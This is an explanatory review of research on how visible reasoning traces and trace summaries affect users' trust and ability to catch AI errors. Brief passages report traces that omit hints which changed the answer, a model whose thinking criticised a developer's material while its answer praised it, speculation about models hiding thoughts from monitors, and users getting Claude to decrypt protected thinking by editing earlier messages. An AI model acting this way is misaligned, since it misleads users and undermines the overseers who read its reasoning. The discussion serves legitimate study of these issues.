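# How seeing a reasoning model's thinking affects users' trust and their ability to catch errors

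## What a reasoning trace is and how its effect on readers is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long intermediate text, often called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Examples include DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o-series and Anthropic's recent Claude models. Many chat products show users this text, or a shortened version of it, with the answer. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments on how people use it. Readers might use the text to catch mistakes they would miss if they saw only the answer. They might also take its length and careful tone as reasons to believe the answer, and so accept mistakes they would otherwise have suspected. Either effect can raise the number of answers people accept, so that number alone can't show whether the text helps them catch mistakes.

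### What the model writes

Suppose a user asks what a jacket cost before a 10% discount brought it down to 72 euros. A reasoning model might write something like this (the example is invented):

> The price is 72 after 10% off. So add the 10% back: 72 + 7.20 = 79.20. Wait, the shop took 10% off the old price, not off 72. So 72 is 90% of the old price. 72 / 0.9 = 80. Let me check: 10% of 80 is 8, and 80 − 8 = 72. Good. The answer is 80.

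The model then gives its answer, which may be a single line such as "The jacket cost 80 euros." The text before the answer, exactly as the model produced it, is the raw trace.

Real traces are much longer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran 12 reasoning models on multiple-choice questions and found that median trace length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens across models. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, so a typical trace was very roughly 600 to 2,900 words per question.

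The "Wait" in the jacket example is a typical deliberation marker, a feature that looks like careful thought. Other markers include "hmm", "let me check", pauses and visible revisions. The correction in that example mattered because the first attempt was wrong, but a reader often cannot tell from the wording whether a step matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured the importance of single steps by cutting a trace off after each one, letting the model finish it many times, and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, a self-check about the problem setup left that rate unchanged, while a later self-check in very similar words uncovered a sign error and raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

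Developers train models to write this way largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded outcome. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that the rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, depended on the correctness of the answer and the format of the output, but not directly on the content of the trace. A trace with a false step could therefore earn full reward if the answer was right.

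A trace may also leave out what drove the answer. Young added misleading hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the model's answer, a judge model classified 69.7% of the traces as acknowledging the hint, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% overall, but by either method a fair number of traces left out a hint that had changed the answer.

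### Raw traces, summaries and explanations

Users may see a trace summary instead of the raw trace. A trace summary is a shorter version, usually written by another model. For the jacket problem, it might read, "Worked back from the sale price to the original price and checked the result." This summary omits the false start, so readers can't see that the model first arrived at 79.20.

Unlike a reasoning trace, a post hoc explanation is written by a model that receives the question together with an existing answer and has to justify it. For example, if an item costs 72 after a 10% discount and the answer given for its original price is 80, the model might explain that 72 is 90% of the original price, so the original price is 72 divided by 0.9, which is 80. If the answer given were 79.20, which is wrong, a model could justify it almost as smoothly by adding 10% of 72, or 7.20, to 72. A two-sided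 explanation is a post hoc explanation that argues both for and against the answer. For 79.20, it would include that calculation and the objection that shops take a discount off the original price.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested each of these displays separately in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. DeepSeek-R1, which exposes its raw trace, supplied the traces. GPT-4o-mini condensed them into summaries, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided and two-sided post hoc explanations. A finding about one display may not hold for another. For example, a raw trace may be full of abandoned attempts, whereas a post hoc explanation contains none unless the model that writes it puts some in.

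The final answer can also differ in content from the trace. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint and searched the trace and the answer separately for words connected with that hint. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases and only in the answer in 0.5%. Keyword matching is crude, since listed words such as "expert", "source" and "evaluation" can occur for other reasons and the search would miss a paraphrase. Still, these flaws would not easily explain so large a difference, which means that a user who sees only the answer can miss things the trace would have revealed.

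### Trust and reliance

Trust is what a user reports feeling about a system, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is what the user does with the system's advice, such as adopting its answer. In everyday speech, people treat the two as the same thing, and some researchers have too.

Research on older kinds of automation gives good reason to measure trust and dependence separately. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as actual dependence. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators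 did a simulated multitasking exercise in which they could hand parts of the job to automation. The kind of task and the workload predicted how they used it, but their general inclination to trust technology and the trust they reported after each trial did not. With so few participants, the analysis could have missed a modest link between trust and use, but the result agrees with the review.

The gap between trust ratings and behavior may not be the same size for chatbots as for cockpits. But an experiment that reports only trust ratings doesn't show what participants would have done with the advice.

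### Measuring whether readers can tell right from wrong

In a more direct experiment, people see a mix of right and wrong AI answers and judge whether each is correct. Researchers can calculate several measures from these judgments.

Correct acceptance is the share of right answers that readers judge to be right. False acceptance is the share of wrong answers that readers judge to be right. False trust starts from the verdict instead of the truth: among all the answers that readers judge to be right, it is the share that are in fact wrong. Palod and colleagues define it as

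false trust = (wrong answers judged right) / (all answers judged right)

Discrimination is how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones, apart from how readily they say "right". The usual measure comes from signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use to study how people pick a signal out of noise:

d′ = z(correct acceptance) − z(false acceptance)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.52 for 70% and about 1.28 for 90%, and about −0.52 for 30% and −1.28 for 10%. The calculation assumes that each answer leaves the reader with some impression of its soundness. Impressions of right answers form one bell curve and impressions of wrong answers form another of equal width. The reader says "right" whenever an impression passes a threshold. The distance between the two curves is d′. A trace can move the curves apart,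 which helps the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. It can also just lower the threshold, so that the reader accepts more right and wrong answers alike.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply this framework to people who receive AI advice. Alongside d′ they estimate the threshold, c, which is negative for people who lean towards accepting. They call the rate of false acceptance the "false alarm rate". This is the standard term in signal detection, but it can be confusing because in experiments where people look for errors in a trace, a false alarm is the opposite mistake, reporting an error in a trace that contains none. Those experiments may also score localization, which is whether the reader can point to the step where the error lies.

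To illustrate the measures, suppose readers judge 100 AI answers, 50 right and 50 wrong, to questions they cannot solve themselves. Readers who see only the answers guess, and they mark 25 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones as correct. Two other groups judge the same answers, each with a different kind of text beside them.

| | Right answers judged right (of 50) | Wrong answers judged right (of 50) | All answers judged right | False trust | d′ |
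|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| First group | 35 | 35 | 70 | 50% | 0 |
| Second group | 45 | 25 | 70 | 36% | 1.28 |

The first group says "right" more often, whether or not the answer is right. Its correct acceptance has gone up from 50% to 70%, but its false acceptance has gone up by the same amount, so these readers give 50 correct verdicts out of 100, the same as the guessers. The second group accepts 90% of the right answers and still only 50% of the wrong ones, so it gives 70 correct verdicts out of 100.

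The experimenter then asks both groups to rate their trust in the system from 1 to 7, without telling them which answers were wrong. Each group accepted 70 of the 100 answers, so both could plausibly give an average rating of 5. The groups accepted different answers, but neither the average rating nor the number of accepted answers shows this difference.

False trust does separate the groups here, but it also depends on the share of wrong answers in the set. If the second group judged 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones at the same rates as before, it would accept 81 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Its false trust would drop from 36% to about 6%, although its ability to spot errors would be unchanged, with d′ still at 1.28. False trust can also be very low for a reader who accepts almost nothing. Someone who accepted only one of the original hundred answers, and happened to pick a right one,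 would have a false trust of zero despite rejecting 49 right answers.

Some studies ask readers for a percentage instead of a yes or no, which makes it possible to measure calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A common method groups the judgments into bands by confidence, finds the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of judgments. A reader who is 90% confident throughout, when half the answers are wrong, is off by 40 points. Good calibration does not guarantee discrimination. A reader who put 50% on every one of the 100 answers above would be perfectly calibrated, but those ratings would not help identify the wrong answers. A standard measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received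 higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

### What earlier research on explanations led people to expect

Before anyone tested reasoning traces on readers, experiments with older systems had created two expectations. One was that explanations make people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people three tasks with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and the AI were more accurate together than either was alone. Adding explanations didn't increase that gain, but made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, much like the first group in the table.

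A later analysis by Berger and colleagues complicates this picture without overturning it. It covered data from earlier experiments, including Bansal's, with 16 conditions in which an AI explained itself, and found no clear overall pattern of people getting better at telling correct AI answers from incorrect ones. In the ten datasets without explanations, people were often too reluctant to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its view in only 34% of cases. Many of these people, such as dermatologists looking at skin lesions, could form an opinion of their own. Someone facing a problem well beyond their ability has less of an opinion to hold on to, so the balance between accepting too much and too little may well shift.

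The other expectation, that longer explanations raise confidence, rests mainly on *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. In its main experiments, 301 people estimated the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o were correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, people distinguished correct from incorrect answers only slightly better than chance (AUC about 0.6). The models' internal probabilities for their own answers did so better (AUC about 0.75 to 0.78), so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be correct.

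To test the effect of length, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 of these people either a long explanation, a short one, or a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Confidence rose with each increase in length, but discrimination did not improve. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no difference. Wording also strongly affected confidence, which was higher after "I am sure" than after "I am somewhat sure". Calibration and discrimination both improved when the researchers kept only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, but they selected these trials afterwards, and no participant used a system designed to match its wording to its confidence.

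The model wrote these explanations after choosing its answers, in response to a second prompt. None of the three systems was a reasoning model, and even the long explanations had a median length of only 64 to 115 words, well below the shortest median trace length of any model in Young's test.

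## How companies have shown or hidden their models' thinking

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, and hid the raw trace. ChatGPT users saw a model-generated summary instead. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 with its raw trace visible, and for a while other companies also showed more of their models' thinking. But by late 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all showed summaries or no text, and raw traces came mainly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

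### From o1 to Claude 4

OpenAI admitted in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, that hiding the trace had disadvantages. It tried to make up for some of them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. Developers who used o1 through the API, the interface that connects a model to other software, didn't even get a summary of the trace, according to Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*. They still paid for the hidden text, which the programmer Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

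DeepSeek's decision to show all of R1's thinking was popular. Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story* called it a "surprise hit" and compared R1 to an assistant who begins by telling you what they think you want and how they plan to do it. Asimov Addendum described the visible trace as hugely popular and thought it put pressure on Western companies. These are commentators' impressions, and R1 was also free and about as good as the much more expensive o1. Platformer put the price and the surprise of a strong Chinese model ahead of the display as causes of R1's success. The comparison with an assistant also concerns whether the model has understood the request, and a model that understands a request can still get the answer wrong.

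OpenAI responded on February 6, 2025, with a more detailed display of o3-mini's thinking. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* discusses the change alongside the release of R1. The display still didn't show the raw trace, but Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, called it "a big step closer" in a post quoted in Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025). Brown also recalled that when OpenAI briefed people before releasing o1-preview with its raw trace hidden, watching the trace live was usually what convinced them that the model was a big deal.

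Anthropic went further on February 24, 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and showed users its raw thinking. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) gives three reasons for this: seeing the thinking would make Claude's answers easier to understand and check, it would help researchers notice when a model thinks one thing and says another, and people found it fascinating. The announcement cites no test of whether users checked answers better. It warns that the thinking may contain wrong or half-baked thoughts, and that models very often act on factors they don't mention in their thinking. Anthropic called the display a "research preview" and said it would weigh the pros and cons again for later models.

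It did so within three months, with the release of Claude 4 on May 22, 2025. Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) reported the move to summaries the same day. The change was small at first. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4*, a smaller model condensed long traces, but only about 5% of traces needed it because most were short enough to show in full. Users who wanted every raw trace could ask the sales team for a "Developer Mode".

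Google made its own switch that week, at its I/O conference, replacing raw thoughts with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers trying out prompts. It had removed raw thoughts from the Gemini API some months earlier. A Google employee confirmed the AI Studio change in *Massive Regression*, a thread on the company's developer forum where developers objected to it.

### What users see in late 2026

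Anthropic's displays are the best documented. *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* covers its chat app, and *Thinking* covers its API. OpenAI has a similar guide for developers. In May 2026, Palod and colleagues also described what the three companies show ordinary users, and they modelled the summary condition of their experiment on it.

| Product | What a user can read | What appears by default | Source |
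|---|---|---|---|
| Claude app | Summary | A "Thinking" section that opens with a click | Anthropic |
| Claude API, newer models | Summary, if the developer asks for it | No text | Anthropic |
| OpenAI API | Summary, if the developer asks for it | No text | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | Summary | Summary in place of the raw trace | Palod and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Raw trace | Depends on the software that runs it | Palod and colleagues |

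The Claude app shows a timer while the model works. Afterwards, the user can click on the "Thinking" section to read a summary of the model's thinking, which Anthropic recommends doing to verify how Claude reached its conclusion. If Anthropic's safety systems flag something in the thinking as potentially harmful, the summary breaks off with a message that the rest is not available.

The API defaults affect users as well as developers. Many products run on Claude or an OpenAI model under another name, and their users have no summary to read unless summaries are turned on. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary unless the developer turns it off, while Opus 4.7 and later models return an empty field unless the developer turns it on. OpenAI may also require a developer's organization to verify itself before it can get summaries from the latest models.

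Agents are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor. Anthropic has started to offer short progress updates that an agent can write between steps. One example in the documentation reads, "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token," and then names the file the model is about to edit. Unlike a trace, an update is written for the person watching. It gives the model's conclusions but very little about how sure the model is or what else it considered.

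Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every token it writes, so what appears on screen depends on the software around the model. This may explain why accounts of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, differ. A developer in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, found that gpt-oss gives full access to its reasoning text, while Palod and colleagues describe the text it shows as commentary, distinct from the actual intermediate tokens.

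### The reasons companies give

OpenAI said it had considered user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring when it hid o1's trace, but it explained only the monitoring. A company may one day want to search traces for signs that a model is manipulating its user, which works only if the model writes freely. If training also rewarded the trace for following policy or pleasing readers, the model could learn to leave those signs out. OpenAI therefore did not train o1's trace this way, but it also did not want users to see what the model might write as a result.

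Anthropic published Claude's raw thinking despite similar worries. It too had not applied its usual character training to the trace, and it warned that users might find the text oddly detached. It thought attackers might study visible traces to find ways around Claude's safeguards. It also raised a possibility it called much more speculative, that a model might hide some of its thoughts if it learned in training that people would see them. So the need to leave a trace untrained doesn't by itself force a company to hide it, and other reasons must have decided the companies' choices.

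Companies likely hide raw traces partly to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. A raw trace is useful for this because it contains the working as well as the answer. OpenAI presumably meant to include distillation when it cited "competitive advantage" in 2024, and by 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic named it openly. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the company's precautions. When a conversation continues, the developer's software sends Claude's earlier thinking back to Anthropic so that the model can build on it. The thinking is encrypted so the developer can't read it, but people found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print it by editing the messages before it. On its newest models, Anthropic now checks whether anyone has changed those messages, and if so returns an error or, if the developer chooses, discards the thinking. OpenAI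 discards earlier reasoning in similar cases from GPT-6.2 onwards. Several Claude models may also refuse a request to write out their reasoning in the answer.

Anthropic gives a safety reason as well as a commercial one for hiding raw traces from rivals who could use them to copy a model. The copy may gain the original's abilities without its safeguards against misuse. Both reasons would still apply if a company were convinced that raw traces helped its users catch mistakes, so the spread of summaries is poor evidence that summaries serve users better.

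One argument for summaries is that few users read or understand the raw thoughts. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, argued in *Massive Regression* that summaries were a real improvement for the Gemini app because it is meant as a universal assistant and hardly anyone reads the thoughts. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of Palod's co-authors, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* that most users can't make anything of the raw text, and that R1 can produce 30 pages of "pseudo-English" on a simple planning problem. He also offered a "cynical explanation" for OpenAI's original decision to hide its traces: perhaps the company realized that people would notice how incoherent they were. That is speculation, but if a messy trace would rightly make a reader doubt the answer, a tidy summary removes that reason for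 doubt.

### How a summary is made and what it can drop

The reasoning model first writes its full trace, which OpenAI says can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. A summarizer then condenses the trace. Anthropic uses a separate model for this, and it works quickly enough for the summary to appear on screen piece by piece. OpenAI's summarizer for o3-mini had its own system prompt (a set of standing instructions), according to TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT update adds canvas sharing and improved reasoning transparency*.

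The summarizer may edit the raw trace as well as shorten it. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* reports OpenAI's statement that a model reviewed o3-mini's raw trace, removed unsafe content, simplified complex ideas and could translate the result into the user's language. At Anthropic, at least, the summary goes to the user but not back to the reasoning model, so it doesn't affect the answer. Kilpatrick made the same point about Gemini, calling its summaries "purely cosmetic".

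Anthropic promises that its summaries keep the key ideas, but they will usually omit an abandoned attempt like the one in the jacket problem. Kambhampati compared this to a teacher who solves a new problem after many false starts, then explains it to the class in whatever order is easiest to follow. The class learns the method but not how close the teacher came to a different answer.

Doubts can disappear in the same way. Suppose someone gives a model a table of hospital staff and asks how many nurses a region will need in 2030. The raw trace might include the following (the example is invented):

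> The table says 4,200. Is that nurses, or everyone who works in the hospitals? The heading is cut off. I'll assume nurses.

A summary might read, "Took the current number of nurses from the table and projected it to 2030." This is a reasonable account of what the model did, but it leaves out that the model guessed what the number meant. A user who knew that would probably check the table.

A summary can also add things. OpenAI's developer guide includes a sample request for the capital of France. The answer is six words long, and its summary is about 75. The summary describes the question as straightforward, mentions the idea of adding a hint of Parisian charm, and states an intention to be clear and direct. None of this helps a reader check the answer. The summary is also in the first person ("I'm looking at..."), as if the reasoning model had written it, although a summarizer did.

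Users can't tell how much a summary leaves out, because they can't see the original. Asimov Addendum complained in 2025 that no tools existed for checking summaries against the full trace. The level of detail also varies by model. On Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the thinking are more detailed than the rest, whereas Claude Mythos Preview summarizes from the first token. o3 sometimes returned no summary even when developers asked for one. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone replied that this was known and expected behavior for certain requests, particularly those that let the model use tools.

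The word "summary" can therefore refer to different things. When an experiment finds that people do better or worse with a summary of a model's thinking, the result depends on what the experiment's summarizer kept, and the companies' summarizers may keep something else.

### What developers say they lost

The clearest complaints came from developers who used Gemini through AI Studio. One wrote in *Massive Regression* that the raw thoughts had let him see where the model had misread him and correct it. He said the thoughts also contained criticism of his material that was replaced by praise in the final answer, and that he would have to guess if he had only summaries. Another developer in *Massive Regression* had relied on raw traces to tune agents, and a third found the summaries "infantilizing".

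Google did not dispute much of this. An employee conceded in *Massive Regression* that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed, especially for debugging prompts and checking the model's assumptions. Kilpatrick agreed that raw thoughts were clearly valuable and said that Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. He also expected that they might become a critical requirement for AI systems as models take on more complex work.

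In *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking*, McCanna warned developers not to promise anyone an audit trail based on what Anthropic's coding tool displays. The displayed text looks like a record of the model's thinking but is a summary of it, and McCanna compared the loss to saving a picture in a compressed format. The full text is encrypted with a key that Anthropic holds, and access to that text requires an enterprise agreement.

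These accounts come from people who chose to complain, and none of them measured how many mistakes they caught with or without raw traces. Still, the accounts are specific, and Google's staff accepted them. The task they describe also suits traces well, because a developer who wrote a prompt knows what it was supposed to mean and can spot a misreading as soon as it appears in the trace. Someone who asks a chemistry question without knowing any chemistry can't check the trace against their own knowledge.

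### How many people open the thinking panel

Companies have published almost nothing about how many users read a model's thinking. The closest thing to a figure is Kilpatrick's remark that the percentage of people "who will or do read" the thoughts in the Gemini app is "very small". He gave no number, and his wording mixes what people do now with what he expected them to do later. He was also defending the decision to hide the text. His claim is still plausible, since he was in a position to know and most people who ask a chatbot something just want the answer.

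Programmers may be more interested than other users in reading a model's thinking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, hides the thinking behind a line that the user has to expand. *Always Show Thinking*, a page offering an unofficial patch that keeps it open, mentions 195 reactions to an online request about the issue. The reactions show that some users care, but they are weak evidence about users in general because the number of people who saw the request is unknown.

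Experiments on reasoning traces usually put the text directly in front of participants. If few people open the panel in a chat app, the effect on the average user could be much smaller than in these experiments. It might also come from something other than the text, because a person who never opens the panel in the Claude app still sees the word "Thinking" and a timer counting the seconds.

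## Hiring decisions with no, brief or long AI reasoning on screen

In a preregistered study, *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to make hiring decisions with advice from an AI. One group saw only a spinner labeled "AI is thinking" before the advice arrived, much like a chat user who leaves the thinking panel closed. Two other groups also saw a brief or extensive account of the AI's reasoning. Halfway through, all participants learned something relevant that the AI did not know, which gave them a specific reason to overrule it.

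### The task

Each résumé consisted of ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The correct decision for each candidate came from a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of the ratings into a probability of being hired. The weights were 1 for education, 1.2 for experience and 1.5 for personality fit, so the personality rating was the most informative. One extra point multiplies the odds of being hired by *e* raised to the weight, which is about 2.7 for education, 3.3 for experience and 4.5 for personality fit.

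Participants had to infer the hiring formula from ten past decisions, and so did the AI. In phase one, participants judged 20 candidates from education and experience ratings alone, the same two ratings the AI had. In phase two, they judged 20 candidates with the personality rating as well, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. Chen and colleagues chose the formula's weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people in phase one and less accurate in phase two.

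The past decisions printed in the paper's appendix show how much information the AI was missing. Two candidates had the same ratings, 3 for education and 2 for experience, but the employer hired one and rejected the other.

For each candidate, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and decided again. The initial decision was meant to stop people from adopting the AI's view to avoid the effort of forming their own. Each correct decision, initial or final, earned 7.5 cents. Participants got no feedback during the task, so they couldn't learn from experience how good the AI was.

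### How the researchers made the two texts

The advice came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its reasoning was far too long to read for every candidate, so Chen and colleagues prompted a model to shorten it. For the extensive version, they requested three alternative reasons supporting the final decision, written in the first person and without the past tense, as if the AI were still working things out. The brief version kept only the first line of argument that led to the decision. The paper is inconsistent about how the researchers produced the brief version. According to the methods section, they cut down the extensive text, but the appendix has a separate prompt for shortening the original reasoning.

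In the paper's printed example, the candidate is rated 1 for education and 3 for experience. The brief text notes that the employer once rejected someone with the same experience and much better education, and concludes against hiring. The extensive text opens with the same paragraph, then adds that the employer hired people with the lowest education rating only when they had the highest experience rating, and that this candidate resembles the ones it usually turned down. The brief text is about 60 words and the extensive one about 175, both far shorter than a typical raw trace.

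The study's reasoning texts are also much tidier than a model's actual reasoning. Chen and colleagues argue in their introduction that a model's reasoning differs from an ordinary explanation because it contains self-checks, inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty, which might help people judge the AI. Their prompts removed most of this. The prompt for the extensive version asked only for reasons in favor of the decision, and the prompt for the brief version required the decision to be "clear and unambiguous". In the example, the claim about candidates with the lowest education rating rests on a single person in the record, but the text uses the word "individuals" and doesn't indicate how thin the evidence is.

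The extensive text is therefore more like a one-sided, after-the-fact explanation written in the style of a trace. Even the original may have been a summary, because the researchers took it from Google's web interface.

### More agreement, including with wrong advice

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, phase one | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
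| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, phase two | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained between phase one and phase two, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

The agreement that Chen and colleagues call "trust" is a measure of reliance. In phase one, showing reasoning raised agreement slightly. The increase just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance with the brief text (p = 0.053) and was clearer with the extensive text (p = 0.005). Agreeing more was sensible here because the AI was better than people at this version of the task.

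In phase two, participants knew more than the AI did, so they had the best grounds to disagree with it. Agreement fell in every group, as it should have, but it fell by 11.5 points in the group without reasoning and by only about 9 points in the groups that saw brief or long reasoning. In this phase, people who saw reasoning agreed with the AI about 4 points more often than people who did not.

All three groups became more accurate with the personality rating, but the groups that saw reasoning gained less from it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's private knowledge. However, they also report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in phase one. This could explain part of the shortfall, because the gain is the difference in accuracy between the two phases and shrinks when phase-one accuracy rises.

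Some arithmetic shows how large that part could be. The decision is yes or no, so each extra agreement with right advice adds a correct decision, and each extra agreement with wrong advice removes one. Let *r* and *w* be the extra agreements with right and wrong advice per 100 decisions, in the extensive group compared with the group that saw no reasoning. Then

extra agreement = *r* + *w*

change in accuracy = *r* − *w*

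In phase one, extra agreement was 2.0 points, so accuracy can't have risen by more than that unless the reasoning made people reject more of the wrong advice. The accuracy gain between phases was 3.2 points smaller in the extensive group, so its accuracy in phase two must have been between 1.2 and 3.2 points lower. Extra agreement in phase two was 4.4 points, which means extra agreement with wrong advice (*w*) was between 2.8 and 3.8 points. Even under the assumption most favorable to the reasoning, almost two-thirds of the extra agreement in phase two was with wrong advice. These figures are rough because they ignore sampling error and assume that both groups received equally good advice.

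The results also don't show that reasoning made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. It may simply have made them more willing to agree with the AI, which in signal detection terms is a lower threshold. Participants probably accepted most of the right advice already, so this change would show up mainly where the advice was wrong.

The length of the text made no detectable difference to how often people agreed with the AI. The extensive group agreed 0.7 points more often than the brief group in phase one and 0.4 points more in phase two. This surprised Chen and colleagues, because research on persuasion generally finds that more elaborate arguments persuade people more. The study could still have missed an effect of about one point, since a 1.3-point gap between the brief text and no text fell just short of significance.

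### Reading time and the artificial task

The text appeared at 20 words per second, and participants could not make their final decision until it had finished. Judging by the printed example, the brief text took about 3 seconds and the extensive text about 9. Chen and colleagues showed the no-reasoning group a spinner for as long as the brief text took, so waiting time is unlikely to explain differences between those two groups. The extensive group waited longer and also saw more text, and the wait itself may affect how careful an AI seems.

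Another problem is that the reasoning appeared at twenty words per second, several times faster than most people read. The researchers used the animation to make sure that participants read the reasoning, but it only ensured that the words appeared on screen. With 40 candidates to get through, many people may have read only the opening paragraph. In that case, the brief and extensive groups would have read much the same thing, and the experiment would be a weak test of the effect of length.

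The task was also deliberately artificial. About 60% of the participants had some hiring experience, but it could not help them much with an invented formula. A manager's personal impression from an interview may be harder to set aside than a rating of 4 out of 5. Chen and colleagues suggest that experts might rely on the AI less because they are confident in their own knowledge, or more if it uses the authoritative jargon of their field.

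No one appears to have replicated the hiring experiment, but a study with a related design did not find that reasons made people follow an AI more closely. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products. They then saw either a cautious or an aggressive portfolio recommended by an AI, with or without a short paragraph of reasons, and could revise their choices. On a scale where 0 was the cautious recommendation and 1 the aggressive one, people who received the aggressive advice ended up 0.37 higher on average than those who received the cautious advice. Including the reasons made no detectable difference to this effect.

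The advice came from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models. No portfolio is simply right or wrong, and people may have firmer views about risking their savings than about an imaginary job candidate. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that showing reasoning always raises reliance, especially since the effect in the hiring task was only a few points.

### Whether longer text raises reliance further

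In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) had people choose routes using AI advice in Japanese, with explanations ranging from 50 to 1,000 characters. In the first experiment, explanations of 100 and 300 characters increased trust and acceptance about equally compared with no explanation. The second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted more advice with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ detectably among 100, 300 and 1,000, and length had no effect on trust ratings.

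The researchers put the threshold at about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words. If a similar threshold applies to hiring, both texts that Chen and colleagues used were already past it, which would explain why the two extra paragraphs had no effect. The exact threshold is uncertain, though, and the route-choice study could not show whether people accepted bad advice, because the choice of route was a matter of preference.

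Steyvers and colleagues found that confidence kept rising as explanations got longer. The apparent conflict with this leveling off may come from what they measured. They asked for a probability, which can move by a few points without changing anyone's decision, so a longer text could make people somewhat surer of advice they were going to accept anyway.

Alternatively, a moderate amount of text may help people most. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals judge 15 short analyses by GPT-5, seven of which had a wrong conclusion planted after sound reasoning. People rejected an estimated 54% of the wrong analyses of medium length, but only 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. Acceptance of correct analyses varied much less, from 72% to 81%.

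The evidence for this is weak. Friedman and colleagues sorted the finished texts into thirds by word count rather than writing the same analysis at three lengths, so each third contained different questions and, on average, only two or three of the planted errors. One or two obvious mistakes among the medium texts could have produced the whole pattern. The longest text was only 150 words, shorter than the extensive example in the hiring experiment.

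In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) used longer texts. They asked 34 people with programming experience whether to accept proposed changes to Python code. Each participant worked with three versions of the AI's advice: a bare recommendation, a recommendation with review comments averaging 320 words, and a version that added detailed explanations averaging another 473 words. Participants had to hover over highlighted code to read a detailed explanation.

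Agreement with the AI was 66.7% when participants saw only its recommendation, 89.2% with comments added and 77.5% with detailed explanations added as well. Trust ratings rose at each step, from 3.41 to 3.77 to 3.99 out of 5, so people reported the most trust in the most detailed version but followed it less often than the version with comments alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail gives reviewers more to object to. One participant, for example, overruled the AI because they thought its arguments contradicted its verdict.

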